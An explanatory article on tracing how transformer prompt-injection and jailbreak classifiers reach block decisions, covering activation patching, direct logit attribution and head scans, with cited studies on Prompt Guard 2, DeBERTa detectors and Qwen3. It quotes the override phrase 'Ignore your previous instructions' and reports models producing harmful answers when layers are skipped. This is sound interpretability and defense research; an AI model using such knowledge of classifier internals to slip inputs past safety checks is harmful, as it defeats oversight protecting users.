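# Tracing a transformer classifier's block decision to attention heads and the paths between them

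## What happens inside a transformer classifier when it blocks an input?

A transformer classifier is a neural network that takes a piece of text and returns one of a few labels. Like current chatbots, it uses the transformer architecture. Security teams use these classifiers to check scripts before they run. Chatbot operators use them to check incoming prompts for prompt injections (text planted to override the chatbot's instructions) and jailbreaks (text meant to get around its safety rules). A block decision is the classifier's verdict that an input should not pass.

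Llama Prompt Guard 2, a detector from Meta, is a typical case. According to Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats*, it labels a string "benign" or "malicious". In Meta's example, "Hello, world!" scores 0.001 and a prompt that opens with "Ignore your previous instructions" scores 1.000. An operator sees only the score, but the model computes many intermediate values between the text and the score, and anyone with a copy of the model can inspect and change any of them. Researchers do both to find out which parts of a classifier produce its block decisions.

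### From tokens to a last vector

Take the input "Ignore your previous instructions". The model first splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a learned vector for each one: a list of several hundred or several thousand numbers. That vector is the starting state at the token's position. Every layer then adds something to it. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, give the update at one position as two additions, first the outputs of the layer's attention heads and then the output of its feed-forward layer:

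state after the layer = state before it + sum of head outputs + feed-forward output

Researchers call this running vector the residual stream. Components "read" from it by taking it as input and "write" to it by adding their output. Because they only add, the final vector at any position is the starting vector plus the outputs of every head and feed-forward layer at that position. A component can cancel an earlier one's output only by adding its opposite.

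An attention head is the part that moves information between positions. At each position it multiplies the residual vector by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. To update the position of "instructions", for example, the head takes the dot product of that position's query with the key at each position it can read. It divides the results by the square root of the number of entries in a key and passes them through a softmax, which turns any list of scores into positive weights that sum to 1. Then it averages the values using those weights, multiplies the average by an output matrix, and adds the result to the residual stream at "instructions". If the weight on "Ignore" is 0.8, most of what the head adds comes from that word.

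The query and key matrices therefore determine where a head takes information from, while the value and output matrices determine how it turns that information into the vector it adds. A head can place nearly all its attention weight on a suspicious word and still add a vector that does not affect the classifier's decision.

The feed-forward layer (often called an MLP, for multilayer perceptron) works on each position separately. It multiplies the position's vector by one matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to each resulting number, and multiplies by a second matrix to get the vector it adds. Ferrando and colleagues describe a common interpretation in which the first matrix holds pattern detectors and the second holds the vector to add when each pattern is present. Once a head has brought "Ignore" and "instructions" together at one position, a feed-forward layer there can respond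 to the combination.

As *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) sets out formally, components communicate across layers and positions only through the residual stream. Feed-forward layers process each position separately, so if the model computes its verdict at a different position from "Ignore", any effect the word has on the verdict must pass through at least one attention head. A feed-forward layer may still transform or even reverse what a head delivers, so heads don't necessarily determine the verdict.

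### Two kinds of classifier

Everything so far applies to both designs in use. They differ in how much of the text a head can attend to and in how the last vector becomes a score.

Prompt Guard 2 is an encoder classifier, so its attention heads can draw on every position in the input, including later ones. The final vector at one position, usually a special marker token at the start, goes into a classification layer that the developers trained only for this task. This layer outputs two scores, or logits, one per label. According to Mozilla.ai's documentation page *Prompt Guard 2*, the input passes if "benign" has the larger score. Like many such detectors, the model builds on DeBERTa, a family of encoders. It accepts only 512 tokens at a time, so Meta recommends splitting longer prompts into segments and scanning each one. The security company ProtectAI offers another DeBERTa detector. ProtectAI's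 *Model Card for deberta-v3-base-prompt-injection-v2* lists a recall of 99.6% and a precision of 90.9%, so the detector missed almost no attacks in the company's test data, but about one in eleven of its alarms was false.

A generative classifier is an ordinary language model used to give verdicts. Its attention heads draw only on the current position and earlier ones. The operator gives the model the script or prompt along with a request for a verdict. The model then multiplies its final vector at the last position by a matrix with one column for every token in its vocabulary, which gives a score for each possible next token. The verdict depends on two of these scores, one for a word such as BLOCK and one for a word such as ALLOW. *Inherited Circuits, Learned Semantics* (Fetterman, 2026) analyzes a generative classifier for PowerShell scripts, which is the main example later on.

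Unlike an encoder classifier, which can return only its labels, a generative model can output other words, so an experimenter who compares only the two label scores won't notice if an intervention has damaged the model so badly that it would output neither label. *Test, then Route* (Thavarasa and Sukumar, 2026) studied how language models follow if-then rules, with block/allow among the label pairs. To guard against this problem, it counted an answer as changed only if the two label words together still held at least 0.30 of the probability.

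The two designs are otherwise similar for tracing, because in both a linear map turns the last vector into scores. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for language models that rate answers through a trained linear layer, adapts the standard experiments by measuring that layer's output instead of the difference between word scores.

### The decision margin

The decision margin is the logit of the block label minus the logit of the allow label. Positive means block. With only two labels, the margin m and the probability p of "block" determine each other:

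p = 1 / (1 + e^(−m))

Prompt Guard's score of 0.001 corresponds to a margin of about −7, and a score that rounds to 1.000 corresponds to a margin of at least 7.6. An operator who blocks only when the probability exceeds 0.9 requires a margin above 2.2 instead of above 0.

Researchers like the margin because it is a sum with one term per component. This follows from the last vector being a sum and the scores being a linear function of it. Bouger, Teglia and Loubet Moundi (2026) use this property to study a 12-layer DeBERTa injection detector. They subtract the classification layer's weights for "benign" from its weights for "injection" to get a direction in the space of residual vectors, then measure how far each head's output extends in that direction. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the starting vector contributes −0.5, one head +3, another head −1 and the feed-forward layers +0.5.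 The margin is then +2, so the model blocks the input even though the second head lowers the margin.

The terms in the sum aren't strictly independent, because models rescale the residual vector before using it (layer normalisation), and the scaling factor depends on the whole vector. Bouger and colleagues leave out the rescaling and call their sum an approximation. Ferrando and colleagues note that holding the scaling factor fixed makes layer normalisation linear, apart from a constant.

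Recording only whether the label changes can miss large effects, because the label changes only when the margin crosses the decision threshold. A margin that falls from +5 to +0.5 has lost nine-tenths of its size, but the input is still blocked. In one of Fetterman's experiments, the average margin dropped from 4.71 to 1.10, yet the label changed on only 87 of 293 script pairs. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain that many components usually contribute and none is decisive, so a yes-or-no measure can give an important component a score of zero and full credit to whichever one happened to change the label. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) similarly argues for using a fractional measure rather than the share of predictions that flip.

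Probability is also a flawed measure of a component's effect, because the same change in the margin can change the probability by very different amounts. A component that adds 2 to the margin raises the probability of "block" from 0.27 to 0.73 if the margin starts at −1, but only from 0.993 to 0.999 if it starts at +5.

The label still determines what happens to the input, so studies report a flip rate (the share of inputs whose label changes) alongside the margin. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that an intervention that damages a model indiscriminately pushes its scores towards uniformity. This shrinks a large margin even if the intervention affects nothing specific to the decision, so they advise checking the two scores behind the margin separately.

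### Activation patching

Adding up contributions shows what each component adds directly to the final vector. It misses any effect a component has by changing the input to later components. It also can't show what the model would have done if the component had behaved differently, and finding that out requires intervening on the model.

Activation patching is the basic intervention. It needs two inputs that lead to different verdicts, for instance "Ignore your previous instructions", which the classifier blocks, and "Follow your previous instructions", which (let us suppose) it allows. The run that supplies a value is the donor run and the run that receives it is the recipient run. Other authors say source and destination, or clean and corrupted. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe three passes through the model, which in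 this case are:

1. Run the model on the "Ignore" prompt and store its internal values. This is the donor run.
2. Run it on the "Follow" prompt and note the margin. This is the recipient run.
3. Run it on the "Follow" prompt again, but overwrite one chosen internal value with the stored one, let the model compute everything after that point as usual, and note the new margin.

If the margin moves towards "block" in the third pass, the copied value carries information that distinguishes the two prompts, and the rest of the model uses it.

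The choice of prompts determines what such an experiment can find. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with the prompt "The Colosseum is in". Patching from the same sentence in Italian locates the components that deal with language, while patching from "The Louvre is in" locates those that deal with the landmark. Neither comparison reveals components that respond only to what its two prompts share. The Ignore/Follow pair can thus reveal components that respond to that change of verb, but not how the classifier catches an attack hidden in encoded text. The prompts should also have the same number of tokens, so that their positions match. Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) used length-matched pairs in *Readable Before Actionable* to test how a model chooses between a weather tool and a calculator.

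Margins differ from pair to pair, so researchers usually rescale the result:

normalised effect = (patched margin − recipient margin) / (donor margin − recipient margin)

An effect of 0 means the patch left the recipient's margin unchanged, and 1 means it moved that margin all the way to the donor's. If the recipient run has a margin of −2, the donor run +2 and the patched run +1, the patch has covered 3 of the 4 units between recipient and donor, an effect of 0.75. The verdict has also switched from allow to block, because +1 is above zero.

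The same effect of 0.75 can also leave the verdict unchanged. If the recipient's margin is −6 and the donor's is +1, a patched margin of −0.75 covers 5.25 of the 7 units between them, but the model still allows the input. Thavarasa and Sukumar, who use the same fraction, therefore report it together with the probability of a flip. The effect can also fall outside the range from 0 to 1, and a negative value means that the patch pushed the recipient away from the donor. When the donor and recipient have nearly equal margins, the denominator is close to zero and the ratio means little, so it is better to pick pairs on which the model gives two clearly different verdicts.

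The formula works in either direction, but the results often differ. Copying from a blocked prompt into an allowed one shows what can cause a block, while copying the other way shows what a block depends on.

### Layers, heads and paths

An experimenter can patch a large piece of the model or a small one.

| Level | What the patch replaces | The question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Layer | The whole residual vector at one layer and position | How deep in the model, and at which position, does the information that separates block from allow become decisive? |
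| Head | The output of a single attention head (feed-forward layers get the same treatment) | Which components supply that information? |
| Path | One component's output, but only as a chosen later component receives it | By which route does it reach the verdict? |

Heimersheim and Nanda recommend starting coarse and refining, because finer searches have many more candidates to test. Fetterman's model has 32 layers with 32 heads each, so one can patch 32 layers at a given position, or 1,024 single heads. There are 507,904 pairs of a head and another head in a later layer, without counting the feed-forward layers or distinguishing whether the first head's output enters the second as query, key or value.

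*Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) used path patching, the most fine-grained of these methods, to analyze how the small language model GPT-2 picks the right name to end a sentence. Path patching can show whether one head acts through another, which patching whole components leaves open. Suppose that patching an early head changes the margin, and so does patching a later one. The early head might act entirely through the later one, or it might write to the final vector directly, with the later head only amplifying the signal. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that both arrangements look identical when one patches a head's whole output, because the change spreads to everything downstream.

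## Why is finding the decisive layer not enough?

Whole-layer patching is the coarsest of these experiments, and it often gives the cleanest result. When a researcher patches the residual vector at the last position, one layer at a time, patches in the early layers have no effect. Somewhere around or past the middle, they start to change the verdict to the donor's, and after that nearly every patch does. Much of this pattern follows from the architecture and would appear whichever heads and feed-forward layers had produced the verdict, so the layer where the effect appears is not necessarily the one that computed it.

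### What a late patch replaces

Suppose a generative classifier receives two scripts of equal length, each followed by the same closing word, "Verdict:". Before the first layer, the vector at the last position is the same in both runs because it comes from the same token, so swapping it between runs has an effect of exactly 0. After the last layer, the scores depend only on the vector at the last position, so swapping it has an effect of exactly 1. The effect must therefore rise from 0 to 1 for any pair of prompts with different verdicts, and only where and how abruptly it rises is informative.

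Because components only add to the residual stream, a patch at a given layer replaces everything they have written at the last position so far. If a head in layer 9 detected a suspicious command and the feed-forward layer in layer 14 converted that signal into a verdict, a patch after layer 20 would transfer the result without identifying either component. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with an invented circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head in the first layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination. Restoring the neuron's output restores the answer, because that output already reflects the head's work. Restoring only the head's output does not restore the answer, even though the answer depends on the head.

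*How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers* (2026) reports an extreme case caused by a programming error. When patching the model StableLM-2, the code fetched the donor's states from the wrong place, so every patch carried nearly final information. Recovery was above 1 and uniform across layers, including the first. The paper rejects this as evidence of location because a first-layer state cannot contain an answer the model has yet to compute.

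A patch in the middle layers transfers less, because later heads can still bring in information from the recipient's own text. In *SafeDepth*, Li and Harris (2026) took the last-position vector at layer 16 from a request for a tutorial on exploiting authentication flaws and pasted it into a run on a request for a tutorial on repairing them. The model opened with a refusal-like sentence, then outlined how developers can repair the flaws. The copied vector apparently carried a tendency to refuse, while the topic still came from the unpatched positions. This is a single example, though a random vector of the same size didn't produce the refusal.

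If patching the last position in a layer scan has almost no effect up to one layer and almost full effect from a later one, the verdict becomes complete at that position somewhere between those two layers. The computation behind it may have happened earlier, at another position. In Thavarasa and Sukumar's if-then experiments, the prompt contained a rule such as "if the number is greater than 5, output dog, otherwise output cat". Patching the number's position in Gemma-3-4B flipped the answer most often at layers 14 and 15, and the effect was gone by layer 20. At the last position, the outcome of the test became decisive only around layers 20 to 22. A scan of the last position alone would have placed the test several layers too late.

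Finding the decisive layer alone would also have left open what the copied vector contained. When the rule calls for "dog" if a condition is true, a vector that holds "the condition is true" and one that holds the word "dog" both lead to "dog". Thavarasa and Sukumar separated the two with donor prompts that reversed the rule, so that a true condition called for "cat". At layers 20 to 22, pasting in the donor's vector left the answer at "dog", because the condition was true in both runs. At layer 23, the same kind of patch changed the answer to "cat" in 99% of cases. The same ambiguity arises in a classifier for scripts, where a patch that produces a block may have copied either "this script downloads and runs code" or the word BLOCK.

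Patching the positions where the information starts helps narrow down the layer where heads move it. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) asked a Llama model to do sums with weekdays. Patching the position of the starting day stopped working after layer 17, which suggested that a head in layer 18 copies the day to the last position but didn't show which head.

### Prompt injection in Qwen3

In *Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) scanned the layers of chat models for the decision to refuse or obey an injected instruction, which is similar to a decision to block. The models wrote ordinary replies instead of classifying inputs. The researchers sorted the replies into compliant and resistant by keyword, then checked the labels with another language model.

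The researchers gave each model the role of a customer service agent for a fictional company, AcmeCorp, and told it to answer only questions about the company's products. They sent 300 queries, made up of direct attacks, attacks hidden in plausible stories, and harmless controls. For the donor, they averaged the last-position vector at each layer over the resistant runs instead of taking it from a single run. They pasted each layer's mean into a run in which the model would otherwise comply and let the model write its reply. The flip rate was the share of these runs in which the model now resisted.

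In Qwen3-4B, which has 36 layers (numbered from 1), patches up to layer 18 had little effect. The flip rate rose sharply from layer 19 and peaked at layer 24, reaching 91.7% in the main experiment. Patching also had no substantial effect in the first 44% of layers in the other four models, which have up to 32 billion parameters.

A large enough disturbance might make any model abandon a reply, so the resistant patch was compared with two controls. For prompts that sometimes led to compliance and sometimes to resistance, patching in the average of resistant runs at layer 24 raised the probability of resisting from 0.57 to 0.93. The average of compliant runs barely changed it, to 0.54, and a random vector of matched size lowered it to 0.15. So the effect depended on the patch's content, at least at layer 24. At layers 28 to 32, even the compliant average began to cause resistance, which makes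 flips at those layers harder to interpret.

Wen and colleagues then patched seven layers, replacing either the whole residual vector, only the layer's attention output, or only its feed-forward output.

| Layer of Qwen3-4B | Whole vector | Attention output only | Feed-forward output only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.6% | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| 8 | 7.1% | 1.2% | 2.4% |
| 16 | 15.5% | 6.0% | 9.5% |
| 24 | 90.5% | 21.4% | 21.4% |
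| 28 | 89.3% | 7.1% | 21.4% |
| 32 | 85.7% | 10.7% | 10.7% |
| 36 | 88.1% | 7.1% | 17.9% |

Patching each part of layer 24 alone achieved just under 24% of the full patch's effect. Most of the signal must therefore have been in the vector that entered the layer. Wen and colleagues call layer 24 a "leverage point" and not a "computation site" because intervening there controls the outcome, but earlier layers built up most of the signal.

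The experiment doesn't show where that earlier computation happens, because it tested layers 16 and 24 but none of the layers between them, where the effect rises. It also counted flipped decisions, which can hide large effects that fall short of a flip.

The signal is compact. Each residual vector in Qwen3-4B has 2,560 entries, but patching only sixteen principal components, the directions along which the states at that layer vary most, gave a flip rate of 89.3%, nearly as high as patching the whole vector. Eight components gave 81.0% and one gave 33.3%. In a related test, eight learned directions reached 85.7%, compared with 38.1% for eight random directions with matched energy. Eight directions also recovered about 90% of the full effect in the 14- and 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 models.

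The low-rank signal at layer 24 could have come from any number of heads, because many heads can write into the same eight directions. Its compactness is therefore weaker evidence of a structured circuit than Wen and colleagues take it to be.

The high flip rates also depended on the donor. On two public collections of more varied attacks, the peak was still at layer 24 but reached only 12.2%. With the model's reasoning mode on, it was 21%, and on tasks in which the model acted through tools, patches at a single position did no better than random vectors. A layer scan alone can't show whether such weak results come from an average donor that blurs different attacks together or from a decision spread over many generated words. A classifier that gives its verdict in one token avoids spreading the decision over many words, but an average donor can still blur different attacks together.

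### Layers after which the answer stops changing

Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026), in *The Hard Decision Layer*, looked for where a model commits to an answer without using patching. They used the logit lens, which applies the model's final normalisation and output matrix to the residual vector from an intermediate layer, skipping the remaining layers. On a multiple-choice question, this gives a provisional ranking of the options at every layer. Their hard decision layer is the one where the option the model eventually picks climbs most steeply in the ranking, averaged over 100 questions.

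The decisive layer was layer 25 of 36 on all four question sets for a version of Qwen3-4B, and layer 18 of 32 on three of the four for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. On one set of commonsense questions, Qwen's provisional answers went from 26% correct, about what guessing gives, to 87%, and its final answers were 86% correct. Llama's provisional answers went from 24% to 63%, but its final answers reached 80%, so the later layers still changed many of them.

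Layer 25 is next to the layer 24 that Wen and colleagues found on a different task with a different method, but this closeness is weak evidence. The logit lens registers only content that already lines up with output words, so a state that settles the answer in some other form can look undecided. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) found that function vectors, which make a model carry out a particular task when added to its residual stream, had very little effect on what the logit lens showed at each layer in Gemma models.

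A sudden jump may therefore mark the layer where the model turns a choice it has already made into a letter. One of Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal's own variations fits this reading. When they labelled the same options with Roman numerals instead of letters, Qwen's accuracy at layer 25 fell from 70% to 57%, but its final accuracy rose slightly, from 72% to 77%.

Bhattacharyya and Wein (2026), in *For What Reason?*, intervened on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B as the models chose between "able" and "unable" in sentences such as "He slept well last night, yet he was ___ to run this morning", where changing "yet" to "so" reverses the answer. In Llama, patching a whole layer's output at the last position flipped the answer from around layer 15 of 32 onward. Patching only the attention output flipped it in a short range of middle layers, and patching only the feed-forward output had almost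 no effect. They conclude that the remaining layers mostly pass on a decision already reached.

They also write that swapping activations in the higher layers cannot reverse the output. That can be true when the swap replaces only a single layer's attention output, which is small compared with what is already in the residual stream. But swapping the whole residual stream vector at the last position can reverse the output, because by the final layer that vector alone determines the scores.

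Later layers may also affect the answer. Bhattacharyya and Wein measured how far each layer's attention output pointed towards one answer or the other. Layers 2, 3, 8, 10 and 12 tended to push towards "unable" whichever answer was right, while layers 6, 7, 15 and 22 mostly pushed towards "able". Layer 22 comes well after the decision is supposedly finished. Patching between the two sentences can easily miss such a push because it is much the same in both runs.

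### Readable information and used information

The common shortcut of looking for the layer at which a probe succeeds can mislead. A probe is a simple model trained to read some property from a network's internal vectors. Wen and colleagues' probe could tell attacks from harmless queries with at least 80% accuracy at every layer of Qwen3-4B, including the first, where patches almost never changed the reply. This is partly because the probe detects whether the prompt contains an attack, whereas the patch tests whether the model will comply with it. The vectors may encode the presence of an attack before they determine the response.

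In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang (2025) avoided that mismatch by probing and patching for the same property. They trained a 12-layer vision transformer to count black shapes in an image. The model resembles an encoder text classifier, except that its inputs are squares of the image instead of words. Its classification layer uses the vector at one extra position, the CLS token.

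By the middle layers, a probe could read the number of shapes from the CLS token with more than 90% accuracy. Yet copying that token from a run on an image with two shapes into a run on an image with one changed the prediction only when done in the final layers. Huang and Chang suggest that in the middle layers, attention is still writing count information from the rest of the image into the CLS token, which would override the copied information.

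The shape positions showed the reverse. In the middle layers, the researchers copied the vector of a shape present in both images from the two-shape run into the one-shape run. This changed the prediction from 1 to 2, although probes recovered little about the count at such positions. In the final layers, probes on these positions exceeded 90% accuracy, but patching them had no effect. After the last attention layer, patching them cannot have an effect, because no attention head remains to carry information from a shape to the CLS token.

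These results come from one model and 20 image pairs. Because the probes were linear, a low score doesn't prove that the information was absent. The results still rule out using a probe's accuracy, whether high or low, as a measure of influence.

Language models can contain the same kind of dead end. In Gemma-4-E4B-it, the last 18 of 42 layers reuse attention keys and values from earlier layers. As *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (2026) points out, this means later computation never uses the states at non-final positions from layer 23 onward. A probe could find a suspicious command in those states, but the command's presence there would not affect the output.

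Li and Harris give a safety example from language models that skip some layers to save computation. At layer 16 of 32, a probe on the last input position separated harmful from harmless requests with an AUROC of 0.946, meaning that a random harmful request outscored a random harmless one about 95% of the time. For 62 of 200 harmful prompts, the probe at layer 20 classed the prompt as dangerous, but the model still gave a harmful answer. An alarm based on the probe would have caught these requests, but the model's later layers didn't turn the same information into a refusal.

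Li and Harris tested whether those later layers mattered by making the model run or skip one of them while it processed the prompt. In one case, skipping layer 21 turned a refusal to write a fake news report into compliance. In another, running layer 20 where the model would have skipped it turned compliance into a refusal. Such reversals were rare: skipping one layer undid a refusal in six combinations of prompt and layer, running one restored a refusal in a single combination, and another 170 refusals did not change. For most prompts, then, skipping one later layer made no difference, much as Bhattacharyya and Wein's account would predict, but for a few, a layer well past the point where harm was readable determined the answer.

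### What the layer leaves unresolved

Suppose the last-position vector at the decisive layer contributes +4 to the decision margin. One head could have contributed all of it, eight heads could have contributed +0.5 each, or some heads could have contributed +7 in total while others contributed −3. If the heads' outputs add up to the same vector in each case, patching that vector has exactly the same effect.

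The vector also doesn't record where its content came from. A classifier might block a PowerShell script because of a download command, an encoded string, or the two together. Patching their positions can show that they matter and roughly at which layer their influence moves elsewhere, as with the weekdays. In a model with 32 heads per layer, at least 32 heads could still be responsible for moving it.

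The total also doesn't show how the heads depend on one another. An early head may find the download command and pass it to a later head that writes the verdict, in which case disabling either one removes the signal. Or two heads may each detect the command and write to the last position independently, so the verdict remains if one is disabled. Heimersheim and Nanda compare the first arrangement to an AND gate and the second to an OR gate. The arrangement affects how easily the classifier could fail. Testing a proposed path requires separate experiments on its parts.

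Opposition between heads is just as hard to detect from a whole layer. Thavarasa and Sukumar found what looks like a strong case in Gemma-3-12B, in the layers where the state at the last position has begun to hold the answer word. Copying the outputs of all the heads in those layers recovered only 0.09 of the difference between donor and recipient. Copying ten selected heads recovered 0.58 and flipped the answer in 91% of cases, so some of the remaining heads were probably counteracting the change. Patching the whole residual vector at the start of those layers had already changed the answer in at least 90% of cases, without revealing this conflict.

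## How is each attention head's part in the decision measured?

Researchers either calculate each head's contribution to the decision margin from a single run, or change the heads one at a time and record what happens to the margin. The calculation takes far less compute, but it covers only part of what a head does.

### Direct logit attribution

The calculation is known as direct logit attribution. Take the final residual vector r at the position where a generative classifier gives its verdict, with h for the outputs of the heads and f for those of the feed-forward layers:

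r = r₀ + h₁ + h₂ + … + f₁ + f₂ + …

The model normalises r and takes its dot product with each label word's output vector to get the two logits. The margin is therefore the dot product of the normalised r with the difference between those vectors, d = u(block) − u(allow). *Mechanistic Interpretability in the Presence of Architectural Obfuscation* (2025) describes d as the axis along which the model has to separate the two answers.

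Many recent models normalise r by dividing it by s, the root mean square of its entries, and multiplying each entry by a learned gain g. Freezing s at the value it had in that run gives each head a contribution of its own (⊙ means entry by entry):

contribution of head i = d · (g ⊙ hᵢ) / s

The heads' contributions, together with those of the starting vector and the feed-forward layers, add up exactly to the margin. But deleting a head may not change the margin by exactly that head's contribution, because it also changes the length of the residual vector, and with it s. Suppose a head contributes +3 to a margin of +4 and everything else contributes +1. If deleting the head lowers s from 10 to 8, the remaining +1 grows to 1.25, so the margin drops by 2.75 instead of 3.

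A head's output is a weighted sum over the positions it attends to, so its contribution can be split further by source token. If a head puts a weight of 0.8 on "Ignore", and the vector it copies from there would contribute +3 at full weight, "Ignore" contributes +2.4 through that head. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) uses this split to compare how much two groups of input tokens contribute to the next word. By the middle layers, though, the vector at "Ignore" also holds information from other positions, so the +2.4 may not come from the word alone.

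The same formula works for feed-forward layers, and leaving them out can be misleading. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) examined a model instructed not to use a certain word, on prompts that strongly called for it. In layer 27, the feed-forward output raised the word's logit by 9.7 when the model avoided the word and by 12.4 when it used the word anyway. The attention output lowered the logit by 1.2 and 0.8, respectively. The feed-forward contribution therefore differed by 2.7 between the two cases, almost seven times the attention difference of 0.4.

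### What the projection leaves out

Direct logit attribution counts only a head's direct effect on the output through the residual stream, not its effect through later components. Suppose a head in layer 3 detects a download command, and a head in layer 12 reads that signal and writes "block". The layer-3 head's measured contribution may be zero even though the decision depends on it. It could even be negative if the vector the head writes points away from "block" until a later component transforms it.

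The method therefore tends to favour late heads, which have few components after them and whose outputs are already in the form that the output layer uses. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) addresses this bias with a tuned lens, a learned map for each layer that translates the layer's vectors into the form used by the last layer. The map captures what later layers usually do with a vector, but doesn't identify which components are involved.

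The method also requires a linear readout. A generative classifier has one once s is frozen, because its output matrix acts directly on the normalised vector. Many encoder classifiers have an extra nonlinear layer between the normalised vector and the output matrix, which complicates the most relevant application of the method so far.

### An influence score for a prompt-injection detector

Bouger and colleagues, whose sum of head contributions came up earlier, developed it into an influence score. They studied Protect AI's *deberta-v3-base-prompt-injection*, a 12-layer encoder. For head h in layer k, the score is a product of three numbers:

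influence = Δ × C × α

Δ is the head's projection onto the injection-minus-benign direction, so a positive value favours "injection". C is the head's share of its layer's attention output, and α is the layer's share of the attention contributions of all layers.

To get the shares, they compute how close a component z comes to the total t that it helps to form:

proximity = max(‖t‖ − ‖z − t‖, 0)

Here ‖·‖ is the sum of the absolute values of a vector's entries. Dividing each proximity by the sum of all the components' proximities gives shares that sum to 1. A head has a proximity of 0 if it writes nothing or if its output points directly against the rest of its layer. In the second case, its influence is 0 however strongly it pushes towards "benign". The product also loses the main advantage of direct logit attribution, which is that the scores add up to the margin.

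Bouger and colleagues averaged the scores over 30,000 prompts, two-thirds of them benign. Most of the top heads were in layers 10 and 11, the last two. L11H6 had the highest or joint-highest average score towards "injection" in all four groups: correctly flagged attacks, correctly passed prompts, false alarms and missed attacks. Its score was 0.13 for false alarms but only 0.03 for correctly flagged attacks. Among correctly passed prompts and missed attacks, L11H6 was also the strongest head towards "benign" when its score was negative. Its direction therefore varies with the prompt, so it isn't simply an injection detector.

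The concentration in the last two layers is weaker evidence than it looks, because projecting onto the output favours late heads anyway. Bouger and colleagues acknowledge that intermediate layers represent information differently from the last one, and suggest using a tuned lens.

They then tested the ranking by ablation, removing the top six heads for correctly flagged attacks and, separately, the top six for correctly passed prompts. They chose each set in three ways: by the full score, by Δ alone, and by contribution alone. F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines precision and recall, was about 0.912 before they removed any heads.

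| Heads most influential for | Chosen by | Loss in F1 | Change in attacks caught | Change in benign prompts passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctly flagged attacks | Full score | 0.014 | −257 | +50 |
| Correctly flagged attacks | Δ alone | 0.009 | −161 | +32 |
| Correctly flagged attacks | Contribution alone | 0.007 | −117 | +8 |
| Correctly passed prompts | Full score | 0.009 | −138 | −9 |
| Correctly passed prompts | Δ alone | 0.015 | −273 | +47 |
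| Correctly passed prompts | Contribution alone | 0.009 | −130 | −8 |

The effects are small. Even the most damaging removal made the classifier miss fewer than 3% of the roughly 10,000 attacks. Backup components that take over for a missing head could explain part of this, and Bouger and colleagues suspect redundancy.

Removing the heads selected with the full score did the most damage on correctly flagged attacks, but on correctly passed prompts the heads selected with the plain projection mattered more, with a loss of 0.015 against 0.009. Removing heads chosen for their part in "benign" verdicts hardly affected those verdicts. With the full score's six heads removed, the detector lost 9 of more than 20,000 correct passes and missed 138 more attacks. The comparison doesn't include a set of six random heads, so it is hard to tell how much of the damage depended on which heads were removed.

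### The pooling layer

The formula for Δ assumes that the classification weights act directly on the final residual vector, but a standard DeBERTa classifier transforms that vector first. In Hugging Face's *Source code for transformers.modeling_deberta*, the model multiplies the first token's vector by a learned matrix and applies a nonlinear function before passing the result on for classification. Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* gives GELU as the default function for DeBERTa-v2, the model type under which Protect AI lists its detector. The DeBERTa developers' code allows GELU or tanh, both of which are nonlinear.

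With D for the learned matrix, b for its bias, φ for the nonlinear function and w for the difference in classification weights, the margin is, apart from a constant:

m = w · φ(Dr + b)

Bouger and colleagues' formula instead uses w · r, which omits the matrix. The matrix matters because w is a direction in the space after pooling, while a head's output is in the space before pooling. The two spaces have the same number of dimensions, so the dot product can be computed, but even its sign may be wrong.

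The nonlinearity makes a head's effect depend on the other components. GELU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns large negative ones into nearly zero. If a head raises one entry of Dr + b from 1 to 3, GELU's output rises by about 2.15. The same increase from −4 to −2 changes the output by less than 0.05.

A better version of Δ would replace w with the direction in which the margin rises fastest at the current r:

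Dᵀ(φ′(Dr + b) ⊙ w)

This direction must be recomputed for every prompt and holds only for small changes. As published, the score is best used to pick candidates. The ablation results don't depend on the assumption, because the detector ran with its own pooling layer after each removal.

### Scanning heads by intervention

Replacing a head's output and rerunning the model gets around both limitations. Every later layer responds to the change, and the readout can have any form. A head scan does this for every head:

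1. Choose pairs of inputs that have the same length, differ in a few tokens, and get clearly opposite verdicts. Set some pairs aside for later.
2. Run the model on both inputs of a pair, and store both margins and the output of every head at every position.
3. Run the recipient input again, but overwrite one head's output at one position with the donor's. Let the model compute everything else as usual.
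4. Record the normalised effect on the margin and whether the label flipped.
5. Restore the head, move on to the next, and repeat for all heads and pairs.
6. Average the results for each head and rank the heads. Patch the top ones together on the pairs set aside.

With 1,024 heads and 300 pairs, scanning a single position takes 307,200 patched runs.

The overwriting in step 3 has to happen before the layer's output matrix mixes the heads together. In many recent models, several heads share the same keys and values, so patching those would alter all of these heads at once. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) avoids this by replacing each head's weighted average of values, which belongs to that head alone.

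The choice of position also limits which heads a scan can find. Patching only the last position reveals heads that write there, but misses a head that detects a download command and writes that information at the command's own position. Zhang and Nanda patch each head at all positions at once, which finds both kinds of head but doesn't distinguish them.

Some heads will rank highest even if all the measured effects are noise. Zhang and Nanda count a head as detected if its effect is at least two standard deviations from the average. If the effects were only normally distributed noise, this rule would still pick out about 47 of 1,024 heads. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026), a study of models that handle images and text, guards against chance findings by using separate data for each stage. It first patched what each of 1,152 heads attended to on one set of pairs. On a second set, it tried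 the top 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 128 heads together (256 for one type of head), and it then ran the chosen group once on a third set. It also repeated each patch on a random group of heads of the same size.

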